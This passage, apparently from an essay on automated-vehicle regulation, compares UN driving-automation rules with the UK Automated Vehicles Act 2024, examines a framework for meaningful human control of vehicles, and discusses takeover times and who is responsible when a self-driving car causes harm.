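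Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests (session report, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs). This makes sense for a vehicle whose passengers never take over, since no one needs to be given time to do so. But the result then depends on how well an authority can judge a manufacturer's argument. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

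All four duties concern safety, so a taxi could fulfil them all without giving its passenger a way to say that she would rather stay behind the lorry.

### The user-in-charge in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses who is responsible for the driving, which the UN regulations leave open. Under the Act, a vehicle drives itself only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A person supervising the car is therefore still its driver, however much the car does, and the operator in Tempe would have been the driver under this definition.

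Once the government has authorised a vehicle as self-driving, the Act allows for two kinds of journey. In the first, a person called the user-in-charge sits where she could take control of the vehicle but isn't controlling it. She cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from the way the vehicle drives itself, such as speeding or dangerous driving. She remains responsible for other things, including insurance and the vehicle's condition, and must be fit and qualified to drive.

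If the vehicle issues a takeover request, she has a transition period in which to respond. She becomes the driver if she takes control, but if she does nothing, she loses her immunity when the period ends, even though the vehicle is still moving by itself. The Act does not set the length of the period in seconds, but requires it to be long enough for her to prepare to take control and then do so. The vehicle must also deal safely with the situation if she fails to take control.

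The second kind of journey has no user-in-charge. A licensed operator oversees the vehicle, and everyone on board is a passenger with no duty to drive.

For both kinds, an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The government can fine this company, order it to put things right or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives the authorities false information about safety or withholds relevant information, and the penalty is heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. Separately, under an Act of 2018, the vehicle's insurer compensates the victims when the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

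The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would bring forward to spring 2026 its pilots of small taxi and bus services without a safety driver. It aimed to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. The immunity has therefore not yet taken effect, and no court has tested it.

### Three roles side by side

The table below compares the three roles. The entries on who answers follow British law as it will stand when the Act is fully in effect.

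| | Supervising driver | Driver on standby | Passenger in a driverless vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main technical rule | UN Regulation 171 | UN Regulation 157 | UN Regulation 185, from 2027 |
| Her duty | Watch the road and act at once | Stay available and respond to a request | None to drive |
| Time before the car acts on her failure to respond | It starts to stop within 18 seconds if she looks away | At least 10 seconds from the request, except after a severe failure | Does not apply |
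| What the car then does | Comes to a safe stop | Performs a minimal risk manoeuvre | Must cope without her throughout |
| Who answers for driving offences | The driver | Not the user-in-charge until the transition period ends | Not the passenger |
| Who answers for the automation's safety | The manufacturer, under product and approval law | The authorised self-driving entity | The authorised entity, with a licensed operator overseeing the journey |

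A driver can move from the first column to the second by pressing a button. UNECE therefore requires the status display of a Level 2 system to be unmistakably different from that of an automated driving system in the same car. Regulation 157 prevents a similar confusion when the driver takes over from the automation. The car may not then switch to a driver-assistance mode that continues to steer and control the speed, because the driver might think the automation was still driving.

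### How a lawmaker's reason reaches the brakes

A legislator who wants tired drivers to arrive safely is not in the car, so they have to influence the vehicle through other people and things. Calvert and colleagues describe this route in their Integrated System Proximity framework. It extends the proximity scale beyond people to include the vehicle and the road infrastructure, and lists the reasons each one embodies and the components that act on those reasons.

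The limits of a vehicle's operational design domain may contain a distal reason, and the way its software weighs speed against distance may contain a more proximal one. The layout of a road is also distal, while a traffic light is more proximal because it gives an instruction for the next few seconds. Only people count as agents in the framework, and the reasons contained in vehicles and roads are those that people have put there.

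Calvert and colleagues summarise the designer's task in a formula:

reasons in the automation → human reasons + *b*

The arrow means that the software should approximate what people have reason to want, and *b* is a safety margin for cases in which it doesn't quite succeed. The paper's examples are extra time for a takeover and a request for confirmation. The formula can't be calculated, because seconds can't be added to reasons, but it shows the purpose of the ten seconds in Regulation 157, which are a margin that lawmakers have set for every manufacturer.

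The reasons in a vehicle can also change, and the framework distinguishes two main ways:

- **Implicit proximal updating** happens during driving. After a near miss, a driver may learn to leave a longer gap, and so may software that learns from experience.
- **Explicit distal updating** is a deliberate change from outside, such as a software update, a training course for drivers or a new law.

In one of the three cases, Tesla changed its software at the end of 2020 so that people could play video games on the central screen while the car was moving. The games were officially for passengers, but nothing stopped a supervising driver from playing them. After media reports, NHTSA opened an investigation into more than half a million cars in late 2021, and within a week Tesla had disabled the games in moving cars. Also in 2021, Mercedes-Benz found that some of its cars could show television and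 internet programmes while moving, reported the problem to NHTSA and recalled the cars.

Both changes were explicit distal updates. At Mercedes-Benz the designers responded directly to the problem, whereas at Tesla the public pressed the regulator, which then pressed the company. Calvert and colleagues add that a driver who had a near miss while playing might also have learned from it, which would be implicit proximal updating. They think the lock helps drivers do their job but doesn't solve the larger problem that supervising is dull.

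The case also shows how much a reason depends on the person's role. At Level 2, a game on the car's screen defeats the purpose of supervision. Regulation 157 allows such activities at Level 3 if the screen switches off as soon as the car needs the driver.

Calvert and colleagues present both explicit and implicit updating as ways to increase meaningful human control, which is too optimistic about implicit updating. A driver who has looked at her phone on a hundred uneventful trips has learned from experience to keep doing it. Software that learns on the road creates a different problem, because an authority approves a known version. Under Regulation 157, the manufacturer assigns an identification number to the software relevant to the approval. A car that gradually learned to follow other vehicles more closely would no longer behave like the one the authority examined. Explicit updates are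 slower, but someone decides to make them and can be asked to explain that decision.

Lawmakers' reasons also differ from country to country. A car approved in one country may have to follow unfamiliar traffic rules in another. In July 2026, carmakers and their suppliers proposed that the approving authority consult the other countries concerned at least 30 days before approving a lane-keeping system for use there (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026). The UN working party has approved the proposal with changes.

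### Whether ten seconds suits everyone

Measured takeover times range from under one second to almost 26 seconds, so no single figure can be right for everybody. Regulation 157 requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition. It also requires the car to wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over, unless there is a severe failure. The regulation does not require every driver to be in full control within those ten seconds, and a manufacturer may allow longer.

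The ten seconds are therefore mainly a requirement for the car, which must be able to keep driving for that long after recognising that it needs help, and then stop by itself. If a driver took 26 seconds to take over, her car would be stationary for the last seven. She might be in some danger from the traffic behind if the car could not reach the hard shoulder, but her safety would not have depended on her reacting as quickly as the average person.

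The rule protects a hasty driver less well, because a minimum time does not help someone who takes over too early. During a takeover request, she can switch off the automation by taking hold of the wheel, provided that the car confirms that she is attentive. It may confirm this because she is looking mainly at the road ahead. The experiments showed that a person can hold the wheel and look at the road before she understands the traffic around her. The car's emergency braking must stay on, and the steering assistance may fade out gradually, but otherwise she is driving.

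Under British law, a standby driver may even be better off waiting. If the woman takes the wheel after two seconds and, not having seen a motorcycle, forces it to swerve, she is the driver and may have committed an offence. Had she waited nine seconds, she would have been immune for any bad manoeuvre the automation made in that time. A court would probably take account of how recently she had taken over, since the law compares drivers with a careful and competent person in the same circumstances. Still, it seems legally safest for a standby driver to use all the time she is given, though few people would realise this while an alarm is sounding.

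### Whether anyone answers when the standby driver does not

Not holding the standby driver responsible for a crash is fair by the principle that responsibility should not exceed the ability to control. If the car hits someone while she is lawfully reading, she could not have prevented it. But nobody else may be held responsible either, which would leave a responsibility gap.

The British scheme largely closes the gap for compensation, because the insurer pays without the victim having to prove which line of software was wrong. It is less clear that anyone answers in the sense that the tracing condition requires. The authorised entity is a company, which can be fined even if no one in it understood both what the vehicle would do and their own responsibility for it. The offence of withholding safety information comes closest to meeting the condition, because it concerns what people in the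 company knew. But it punishes dishonesty or concealment towards the authorities, so it would not cover an engineer who openly documented a bad decision, such as Uber's one-second delay before braking, and was never challenged.

Suppose the woman faints, the transition period ends and the car begins to stop in its lane. She has lost her special immunity, even though the company designed the manoeuvre and the car carries it out. The ordinary criminal law would probably excuse someone who was unconscious. It would be less likely to excuse a person who was merely slow to respond, perhaps because she had been asleep, although she too had no influence on where the car stopped. The company's duties continue, so she would not have to answer alone.

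With a supervising driver, by contrast, it is easy to find someone to blame, because Regulation 171 repeatedly states that she remains responsible. That statement does not settle a lawsuit. In the Key Largo case, the jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla although the driver was supposed to be supervising. UNECE also forbids manufacturers to mislead customers about what their systems can do, but it admits that neither the regulation nor an approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the instructions. A driver can therefore still be responsible for a system she does not understand.
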